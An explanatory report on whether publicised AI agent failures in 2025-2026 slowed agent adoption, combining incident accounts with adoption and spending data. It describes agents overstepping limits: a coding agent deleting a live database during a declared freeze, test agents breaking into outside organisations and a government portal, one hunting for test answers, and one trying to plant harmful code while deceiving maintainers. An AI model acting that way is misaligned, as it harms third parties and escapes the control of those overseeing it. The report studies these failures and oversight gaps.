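# Whether visible AI agent failures slow the use of autonomous agents, and why lightly supervised use continues

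## AI agents, how they are supervised, and the failures of 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal a person gave it by taking actions through tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending email. A chatbot, by contrast, leaves the person to act on its answers. Companies use agents to write software and handle office work, and consumers use them to send email and buy things. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted a customer's database, took a cloud service offline and broke into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in their tasks. People have continued to give agents work, often with little checking. It is unclear why, or whether the failures made any difference. A frightening incident could slow the use of agents, have no effect, or speed it up, for instance by showing people how capable agents are.

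### What an agent does and who checks it

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that discount codes have stopped working. The agent opens the shop's code, finds a likely cause, rewrites a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries again and puts the corrected version on the live site. This may take dozens of steps, none of which the owner specified. At each step the agent uses permissions the owner gave it, perhaps without much thought, to read and change files and to reach the live site and the customer database behind it.

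In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that published definitions of an agent differ, though most describe a system that perceives and acts in some environment and works through several steps on a user's behalf. They look at how much a system does between moments of human involvement rather than drawing a sharp line between agents and other AI systems. *Autonomy* is the usual word for how much an agent may do before a person has to approve or check it. *Supervision* is any check on the agent's actions, by a person or by software, before, during or after they happen.

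Under the strictest supervision, the agent stops before every action and shows an approval prompt, where a person can allow or refuse that action. The shop owner would get a prompt for each file edit and each test. A looser arrangement uses prompts only for steps that are hard to undo, such as changing the live site. An even looser one relies on software for the checking. One program blocks commands on a forbidden list, while another monitors the agent's actions as they happen and stops the run or alerts a person if something looks wrong. A company may also just keep a log and search it later, which can explain damage but not prevent it. Or the user may turn all of this off and look at the result when the agent has finished.

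*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures and weaknesses, divides the same range into four levels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. An agent that issues several consequential commands without separate approval, within a task a user assigned, counts as semi-autonomous. A bot that picks and posts text in an endless loop without human approval counts as fully autonomous. The label depends on the authority the agent exercised in the event, regardless of the product's marketing.

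An agent's autonomy therefore depends on its set-up as well as its model. The same model on the same task can fail differently in two companies if one lets it do more between checks. Wang and colleagues sorted failures into 12 kinds and found every kind at both low and high autonomy, which suggests that approval prompts are not a cure. The form of the failures did change with autonomy. The high-autonomy cases included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent.

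### Incidents, near misses and three meanings of "deployment"

Here, an *incident* is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from a narrower definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD definition requires actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a *hazard*. The everyday term *near miss*, which covers many of the same events, means an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An event can be both a near miss and an incident in the wider sense if an agent oversteps its limits and somebody stops it in time. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect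 reports of near misses as well as accidents, because both can reveal the same faults.

"Deployment" is the more ambiguous word, because it can mean at least three things: *breadth*, the number of people and organisations that use agents and the number of tasks they use them for; *autonomy*; and *release pace*, how quickly developers (the companies that train AI models) release more capable models. An incident may affect these differently. A shop owner who has lost a customer database may keep the agent but remove its access to the live site, so breadth stays the same and autonomy falls. A developer may hold back its next model while its customers give the current one more to do. Bad news and new products can also arrive together. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that, a day after launching its first coding agent, Meta admitted that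 one of its models had broken into another company.

Developers also use their own models inside the company, where customers don't see it, including models they have not released. Delaying a release does not by itself reduce this *internal deployment*. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 came from this use or from tests that outside firms ran for the developers.

### Failures in customers' hands

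Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 its agent deleted a company founder's live database, although the founder had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction several times. The agent itself reported that it had deleted everything without permission, but only after the deletion was complete. Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it did not need approval for each command and the user had delegated the overall task.

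Amazon had a similar failure the same year. According to Wang and colleagues, its Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours while trying to fix a bug. In both cases the agent had an ordinary job and real permissions, and nobody was attacking it.

### Failures in developers' tests

The 2026 break-ins arose in a different setting, the tests developers run before releasing a model to measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks and decide which safeguards it needs. Developers give the model a practice target inside a closed environment and often switch off the filters used in customers' versions. The table gives dates for six cases in which agents went on to act against real organisations, ordered by when the public learned of them. Claude is Anthropic's family of models and Gemini is Google's.

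| What happened | When | Developer or tester learned of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | July 9–13 | July 19 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Agents acted against real people in a UK government test | July 25–28 | July 28 | UK AI Security Institute |
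| A Claude model entered a fourth organisation's system | January | August | Anthropic, September 9 |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Late July | Google, September 18, after a newspaper asked |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal | June 18 | August 11 | Australia's prime minister, September 24 |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model for internal use only and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning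 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered OpenAI's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In its first disclosures, OpenAI (2026) also reported that they had accessed four accounts on four other services. None of these intrusions raised the agents' test scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its staff later reviewed about 17,600 logged actions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, ten days after the activity began, and the company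 linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

People inside OpenAI noticed some signs of the problem during those ten days and in the weeks before them. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the team had seen in May, so they could not judge what the signs meant.

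Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the worst case, the model accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful code that the model had put online ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed anything.

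That search, which Anthropic had an AI agent carry out, missed a case. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* recounts that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January and kept going until it used up its computing allowance. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

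Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered an unnamed company's systems during a test with Irregular. A source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had also changed things there. Google's three cases involved Irregular too. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the affected developers in late July and has since fixed the faults. Several headlines about different developers therefore stem largely from one contractor's set-up.

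Google kept quiet about the break-ins for about seven weeks. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google said that they did no harm and so did not require public disclosure, and that the model had behaved properly by stopping once it recognised the systems as real. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied that models were exceeding their bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks. The dispute is partly about what counts as an incident. Google has a case if an incident requires harm, but not if crossing a limit is enough. The wider definition has a practical advantage, because the company responsible does not get to decide alone whether anyone was hurt.

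The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the clearest near miss. It had deliberately given its agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. The institute's security staff noticed odd traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm. The institute acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that they were stopped by someone's vigilance rather than by a technical barrier.

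In the Australian case, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government that one of its agents had breached a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent entered the portal on June 18. It saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government does not believe that the agent reached personal information. OpenAI found the breach 54 days after it happened, in a review of past agent activity, and took another 30 days to notify the government by emailing a public mailbox. It said it had needed those 30 days to validate the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and ordered an urgent review, as reported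 in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

On September 16, OpenAI released a framework for reporting incidents, along with six other cases it had not previously disclosed. Earlier that month, it had told ITPro that its wider review of agent activity was still under way. Not all of the activity that OpenAI and outsiders have found is serious. For example, Reuters found agents leaving spam-like notes for one another on about ten small websites, including a chemistry teacher's.

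### What a buyer can learn from each kind of failure

The Hugging Face breach is a poor guide to how an agent bought by a company will behave, because the agents involved had orders to attack something and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. UK AISI says that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. Failures like these show the upper range of what a model can do and how well its developer contains and monitors it, but they provide little evidence of how often a paying customer's agent will cause serious damage.

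These incidents still have some relevance to ordinary use. OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent only to find information about public spending on medicines, a task any customer might set, and the agent found a way into the portal when it was denied some of the data. Anthropic's test models lacked the outer filters but had their normal safety training, so whatever made them carry on is presumably also present in the product, beneath the filters. The delays in the table involve some of the best-equipped AI companies in the world. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that if OpenAI cannot see its own agent entering someone else's system as it happens, an ordinary company should assume that it cannot either, unless it installs purpose-built monitoring.

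Replit's deletion is more directly relevant to the buyer. An agent with broad permissions made a mistake during a routine task, and the danger didn't depend on an attacker or an unusual capability. Kumar and colleagues count 92 records of failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which had consequences for a real party. The records include destructive commands, publication nobody had asked for and failures of physical machines. Kumar and colleagues also examined InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, and found that all 1,054 of its cases start from an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could therefore pass the whole test and still delete the shop owner's database by mistake.

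### Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

Counting public incidents can't settle how dangerous agents are. Let *R* be the number of tasks that agents carry out in a year, *f* the fraction that go wrong, and *d* the fraction of those failures that become public. A catalogue of public reports will then hold roughly *R × f × d* entries. Buyers want to know *f*, but they can't work it out from the catalogue because even its compilers know neither *R* nor *d*. If the count doubles, agents may have become twice as unreliable, they may be carrying out twice as many tasks, or people may be looking twice as hard for failures.

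The summer of 2026 shows how much *d* can change. The break-ins in the table took place between January and July, but the public learned of all of them in the ten weeks from July 16 to September 24, largely because one disclosure prompted searches elsewhere. A chart by date of publication would show a sudden rise in misbehaviour, though at least part of that rise would be due to increased searching.

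Kumar and colleagues were unusually strict in compiling their catalogue. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, gathered 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records for the years 2022 to 2026. Merging matters because the same event can be listed more than once. The OECD's public monitor, for example, has two entries that appear to describe the same event: *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). Of the 487 records, 184, or 38 per cent, involve actual harm. This percentage is not the chance that an agent failure does harm, because the catalogue combines observed failures and attacks, nearly all of which caused harm, with 285 weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, only five of which did. More research of this kind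 would lower the percentage even if agents had not changed.

The registry's figures on autonomy are the ones most likely to mislead. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with real harm is 8 per cent for assistants, 8 per cent for approval-gated copilots, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. Approval prompts may reduce harm, but these figures do not show it, because only two of the approval-gated records come from the field. The rest are researchers' findings, which seldom involve a victim. The registry's own recalculation for the full catalogue, as if each level had the same mix of sources, gives 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no steady rise as autonomy increases. With so few approval-gated field cases, this does not prove that approval makes no difference either. The registry's authors disclose that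 their employer sells security products for agents. That conflict of interest would normally be a reason to expect inflated claims, but they argue against the interpretation of their data that would best help sell such products.

Wang and colleagues selected their 695 incidents differently. They started from 3,754 entries in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as these stood on June 17, 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures. Searches for product names, tags and the words "agent" and "bot" produced 950 candidates, of which they discarded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure or no breakdown between an agent and a person. They then checked a sample of 280 entries that the search had passed over and found that 23 of those qualified too. At that rate, about 230 of all the skipped entries would qualify. The two repositories also overlap little. One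 had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six of those events appeared in both.

The study of 695 is larger than the registry of 487 mainly because they count different things. Wang and colleagues include low-autonomy systems, such as the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023, and exclude demonstrations that harmed nobody. Kumar and colleagues include hundreds of such demonstrations. Neither number is a total count of agent failures, and both depend on somebody making the cases public. Ezell and colleagues note that contributions to such databases are voluntary and usually lack the agent's logs and written reasoning, so readers often cannot tell why a failure happened, let alone how often such failures occur.

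Developers and testers can sometimes report the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500. UK AISI found 10 in 122, about one in 12. The second rate is nearly two thousand times the first, even though one model, Mythos 5, was involved in both, because the tasks, the internet access and the thoroughness of the search all differed. Neither rate can be applied to coding agents in offices. Calculating a rate for those agents would require data on how many tasks they carry out and how many go wrong, which only the companies that hold the logs could publish.

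## Use of agents before and after the failures

People and businesses used AI agents more in the autumn of 2026 than they had in the spring, before the break-ins became public. The failures may still have slowed adoption, since use was already growing fast and might have grown faster without them.

### How to tell slowing from speeding up

An agent that has 100 users and gains 10 per cent a month will have 121 after two months. If an incident makes the news at the start of that period and growth falls to 5 per cent a month, it will have about 110. Its developer can truthfully announce that use has risen since the incident, even though the agent has about 11 fewer users than it would otherwise have had. To measure an incident's effect, researchers should compare actual use with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the incident. They cannot observe that directly, so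 they estimate it from the earlier trend or from similar products that had no incident.

Acceleration would mean more than 121 users. Growth of 15 per cent a month, for instance, would give 132. Even then, showing that the incident was responsible would require several months of earlier figures, to check that growth was not already rising, and a comparison group, such as customers in a country where the story got little coverage. Price cuts or new models released in the same weeks could also affect growth, and few weeks in 2026 had neither. A slowdown would need the same checks. If monthly growth had gone from 14 to 12 to 10 per cent before the incident, a fall to 8 per cent afterwards may just be the old trend continuing.

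### Business use through the summer of 2026

The closest data to a measure of agents alone come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It classes traffic as agentic, human or mixed, using signs such as how often a model calls tools. Agent traffic there grew 14-fold in the six months to August 2026, an average of about 55 per cent a month, while human traffic grew 2.8-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agent traffic dipped in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach, but it had also dipped in April, before any of the summer's disclosures. Traffic is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes, and more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from rereading earlier material. Longer tasks can therefore raise the count even if nobody gives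 agents more tasks.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks the AI spending of more than 70,000 US customers (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026). It counts a business as an adopter if it pays for any AI, whether one chatbot subscription or many coding agents. In October, 56.8 per cent were adopters (Ramp, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). The share rose by 0.4 percentage points in August, 0.6 in September and 1.0 in October, so growth sped up while more break-ins were becoming known.

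For Anthropic and OpenAI, the table shows the monthly change since the spring, in percentage points, in the share of Ramp's businesses that paid each company. The figures come from the two reports above, along with Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* for July and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* for September. Entries marked "about" are differences between published shares and are approximate because Ramp revises its data.

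| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| June | about +1.4 | about 0 |
| July | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| August | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| September | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| October | +1.1 | 0 |

August, the first full month after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, was the weakest month for the two companies together. If Anthropic had kept up July's pace, roughly another 1 per cent of Ramp's businesses, or some 700 firms, would have been paying it by the end of August. This is some of the better evidence that the disclosures slowed anything.

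The failures may not have caused the August slowdown. Anthropic's gains had been shrinking since May, and Ramp had already described slower adoption of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in its report on July. August may also be a slow month in general. Inc. Russia noted that in 2025 the share of Ramp's businesses paying for AI barely moved from August to October before rising again. Replit's agent had deleted a customer's database that July, but it seems unlikely that one failure at a much smaller company held back AI purchases across the economy. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the best-known break-in of 2026, had its best month of the second half of that year in September, when it released GPT-6.

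Spending seems to show a much sharper break. Ramp's customers spent 42 per cent more on tokens in July than in June, then only 1.5 per cent more across August and September together, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. The number of tokens kept rising while the price of each fell, although the timing of the spending slowdown fits the Hugging Face breach very well. A million tokens cost Ramp's customers an average of $1.15 in March and $0.68 by September 9, according to Inc. Russia. In October, spending rose 1.65 per cent while the average price fell 21 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought about 29 per cent more tokens that month (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29).

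Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes the flat spending to price competition and customers' thrift. OpenAI halved the price of two GPT-6 models in September, and businesses have set budgets for their staff and moved some requests to cheaper models. This explanation fits the spending figures well but does not quite rule out an effect of the incidents. Lower prices should increase use by themselves, so customers could have become a little warier of agents and still bought more tokens.

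The spending data also show AI moving into new kinds of work. Customer support teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Part of that rise may reflect a fall in engineering teams' spending from its summer peak, even though their usage rose. Still, a business worried about unpredictable AI systems would be unlikely to start using them to serve customers.

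The US Census Bureau covers a broader range of businesses than Ramp, whose customers include many technology companies. Every two weeks it asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share saying yes rising from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026. The figure available on August 23 was 22 per cent. These three figures suggest that growth sped up, from about half a percentage point a month until August to more than a point a month afterwards.

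Three data points are too few to show a change in the trend, especially since one is rounded and each survey goes to a different part of the Census Bureau's panel. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time to smooth the data and found a steady rise since February among firms of every size, reaching 40.7 per cent for those with at least 250 employees. The rise did not visibly speed up or slow down in July.

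Comparing the Census figures over longer periods is risky because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that measured use jumped from about 10 to about 18 per cent when the question was broadened from AI in producing goods and services to AI in any business function. A chart running from Replit's failure in July 2025 to the summer of 2026 would therefore show a surge caused largely by the new wording. Use had also dipped in the older series. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent. There was no wave of break-ins at the time, so adoption can evidently stall for other reasons.

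Both trackers count AI of any kind, and neither measures how closely people supervise it. A shop owner who takes away an agent's access to the live site still counts as a user in both. In a December 1 note, described in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Ramp's economists looked for a sign of autonomy in Sunday use. An agent that ran around the clock would do a seventh of its work, about 14 per cent, on Sundays. Sunday's share of business token use was 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

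The data are better evidence that employees start the agents than that they supervise them. An employee who launches an agent on Tuesday morning and approves everything unread produces the same weekly pattern as one who checks each step. The fall since 2025 may also have come from a change in customers, if the early heavy users were start-ups whose staff worked weekends. Even so, the note usefully corrects the impression that businesses had handed their work to agents that run day and night. Most had not done so by the summer of 2026, so there was less unattended use for the disclosures to interrupt than the industry's advertising would suggest.

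### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing only after the third quarter. Its annualised revenue, which combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

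OpenAI's growth accelerated in the third quarter, when the public learned of both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. The company said annualised revenue grew more than 70 per cent in those three months, which implies it started from less than $30 billion. This timing does not fit well with the idea that the breaches scared customers away. Any effect of the disclosures would have had to stay hidden for a whole quarter and then appear in October. That is possible for large customers with long contracts, but Ramp's economist had heard that such contracts did not bind businesses much.

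A revenue figure of $70 billion for September also circulated, but comparing it with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that revenue collapsed. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) traces the $70 billion figure to investors who took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70 per cent growth that OpenAI had reported.

The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2, which users liked less than GPT-6. This fits spending data in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. Customers were apparently moving between developers as new models appeared. Concern about unsafe agents is unlikely to explain the shift to Anthropic, which had disclosed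 break-ins of its own.

Price cuts are a second explanation, since OpenAI could have been selling more tokens for the same money. A third is that the market was nearing saturation. The share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI was 40.6 per cent in October, the same as a year earlier. These explanations can all be true at once.

The incidents may have reduced OpenAI's revenue indirectly. After several cases of unintended behaviour by its models, OpenAI cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. If this left OpenAI with a weaker product to sell in the autumn, then concern about safety did reduce its revenue, but the concern was OpenAI's own rather than its customers'. Nobody has shown how much the cancelled model would have earned. So although the flat revenue is good evidence that OpenAI's business slowed, it does little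 to show that its agents' misconduct was the cause.

### Personal agents launched after the disclosures

Three of the developers involved in the summer's disclosures later offered consumer agents that could use people's email, calendars and money. Meta was first, launching Muse in the United States on September 8, about a month after admitting that one of its models had broken into another company. Ten days later Muse was the most downloaded free app in the US App Store. It passed 10 million users in the US and Canada in about six weeks, and around a quarter of them used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Shopping was the most common use.

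OpenAI announced its Dots on September 29, five days after Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* remarked on the irony of releasing agents that work with minimal supervision just after the company's own agents had got it into trouble. At first, only subscribers to more expensive plans could use Dots. In early December, OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month plan and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and added a screen where they can watch and stop an agent's tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Anthropic moved more slowly, releasing Claude Duet on October 21 as a preview, with a waiting list, for paying customers in the United States.

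All three agents run on cloud computers, so they can keep working when the user's own devices are off. The table shows the limits each developer places on what its agent can do.

| Agent | What it may do without asking | What needs the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Work on a task up to the point of sending or buying | Sending email; making purchases |
| Dots | Research in the background with read-only access to connected apps; take other actions that its built-in rules permit | Changing passwords; permanently deleting data; anything the user adds to the list |
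| Claude Duet | Check connected apps every few hours; take other actions that an automatic check approves | Sending potentially sensitive messages; payments; signing documents; deleting information |

The entry for Muse comes from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026), a Japanese comparison of Muse and Duet. The entries for Dots come from Engadget and from Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*. Duet also will not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

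These rules would have been relevant to a failure like Replit's, since both Dots and Duet must ask before they delete data. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* explains that for actions outside Duet's approval list, an automatic classifier decides instead of the user. Anthropic limits the number of prompts because too many "teach people to tap through them". OpenAI released Dots knowing that it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Its safety documentation reported some moderately serious cases in testing, but no severe breaches.

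Muse's first six weeks are strong evidence that the disclosures did not put most interested consumers off. Some may have been put off, but Meta had no comparable agent on sale before July, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare. Other signs are mixed. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that Muse kept 23 per cent of its users after 14 days, against an average of 16 per cent for rival AI apps. That is a good result for an app, but most people who tried Muse had stopped using it within two weeks. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that many consumers did not trust agents with their credit cards or with decisions about what to buy. Amazon cited privacy and security as its reasons for blocking Muse from its shopping site, although it also has a commercial interest in how people reach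 the site.

### Replit, Amazon and OpenClaw after their own troubles

The industry-wide figures mix companies that had incidents with companies that did not. Comparing one product's use before and after its own failure is a closer test.

Replit is the clearest case of a company that kept growing after its agent failed publicly. By its own figures, its annualised revenue rose from about $10 million at the end of 2024 to $100 million in June 2025, the month before its agent deleted the customer's database. In September 2025 Replit reported annualised revenue of $150 million and more than 40 million users, and raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. It raised more in early 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion.

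Replit added about $16 million of annualised revenue a month both before and after the deletion, though its monthly growth rate fell from roughly 50 per cent to roughly 15. The dollar figure, which shows no slowdown, is probably the better guide, because hardly any company sustains 50 per cent monthly growth for long. At that rate, Replit would have reached well over $300 million in annualised revenue by September. The deletion could still have had a small effect, perhaps a few million dollars, that announcements months apart are too infrequent to reveal.

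Replit began separating each customer's live database from the development copy, which made it harder for an agent working on the code to destroy real data. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. On the day it announced the September funding, Replit released a new version of the agent, which it advertised as able to work longer without help, for up to 200 minutes.

AI's role in Amazon's outages is disputed. The company's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, one lasting about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note had listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors behind a run of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date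 internal page. If Amazon is right, the outages were not agent failures in the sense used here, because a person took the action.

Amazon tightened its checks anyway. Business Insider reported a 90-day period of stricter rules for about 335 of its most important systems, including a second reviewer for code changes. The company kept its AI tools, and had earlier set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use them every week. Autonomy seems to have fallen, with little or no change in breadth. The extra reviews presumably slowed some work, but only Amazon knows how much AI-assisted code its engineers released before and after.

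OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and can reach the user's files and accounts. It became popular in late January 2026, and security researchers almost immediately found malicious add-ons and installations left open to the internet. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, users can bookmark a project publicly by giving it a "star". OpenClaw had about 140,000 stars at the start of February and nearly 250,000 a month later. Stars don't show how many people run the program, but the increase shows that interest continued despite the warnings.

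Larger companies followed OpenClaw with similar tools. In March, Anthropic began letting subscribers use their phones to have Claude carry out tasks on their computers. CIO Dive described this as the latest in a string of such moves by AI companies after OpenClaw's release. SiliconANGLE (2026), also covering the launch, warned that attackers could hijack agents like OpenClaw and take over any data and systems the agents could reach. Anthropic had added protections against this but still advised users to keep Claude away from sensitive data during the preview.

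No product or data series from 2025 or 2026 shows that an incident made the use of agents grow faster. OpenClaw comes closest, because its security problems and its growth made news at the same time, and its rivals then gave their own agents more autonomy. But popularity also attracts security researchers, so the growth may have led to the warnings. Rivals also had enough reason to copy a popular product, whether or not it was safe. The warnings may have brought OpenClaw some users by making it famous or by showing how much it could do. Testing this would require daily counts of new installations before and after a particular warning, in places where it was widely reported and places where it was not.

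## What companies report doing when their own agents fail

Most of the evidence on how much companies let their agents do comes from surveys in which executives describe their own organisations. Usage and spending figures do not measure this. Many executives report that AI has overstepped its limits and that they have held back a project, yet nearly all would still let AI do some things on its own.

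### Restricted projects and rewritten policies

Salt Security sells software that protects the connections applications and agents use to exchange data. In its September 2026 survey of 500 executives in the United States and Britain, 92 per cent said they would allow AI some independent action, 77 per cent had seen AI act outside its limits, and 64 per cent had restricted, delayed or cancelled a project.

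If all three percentages refer to the same 500 people, at least 69 per cent (92 + 77 − 100) had seen AI overstep its limits and would still allow it some independence, and at least 13 per cent (77 − 64) had seen it overstep and had not held back any project.

The 64 per cent is the most direct sign in these surveys that companies pull back, but it combines responses with different effects. Removing an agent's access to a payment system reduces its autonomy, cancelling a project reduces how widely agents are used, and a delay may only postpone a launch by a few weeks. An executive who had done one of these things once counts the same as one who had stopped every project.

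Another Salt survey produced a much lower figure for misbehaviour. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, the company's research arm asked more than 380 security and technology professionals whether an agent had done something unintended, unexpected or unauthorised in the past 12 months. Just under half had confirmed or suspected a case. More than four in ten of those, or about a fifth of everyone asked, said an agent had changed or deleted data. Salt put different questions to different people, so the gap between 77 per cent and just under half doesn't show a trend. It does suggest how much such figures depend on the wording and on who answers.

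Only 17.5 per cent of the security professionals could automatically stop an agent that began to misbehave. Most would have to intervene manually or take the whole application offline. A company that can't stop an agent automatically has good reason to restrict it beforehand, since it may not be able to do so in time once something goes wrong.

IBM's September survey was larger and asked about policy. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between September 14 and 24. Market Business News reports that 80 per cent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those, 40 per cent had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. This means that 48 per cent of all respondents reported an incident that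 reached their leaders but led to no policy change, compared with 32 per cent who reported a change.

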